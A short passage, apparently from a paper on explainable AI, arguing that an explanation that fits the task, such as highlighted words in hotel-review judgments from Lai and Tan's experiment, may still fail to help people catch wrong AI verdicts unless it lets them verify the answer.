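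A good fit between explanation and task may also not be enough for appropriate reliance. In Lai and Tan's experiment, highlighted words did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, even though they suit the task of judging a hotel review because readers can take them in while they read. Cognitive fit concerns how easily people can use information, while the verifiability account concerns whether it lets them check the answer. An explanation that is easy to use but impossible to check could make people faster and more confident without making them better at rejecting bad advice.
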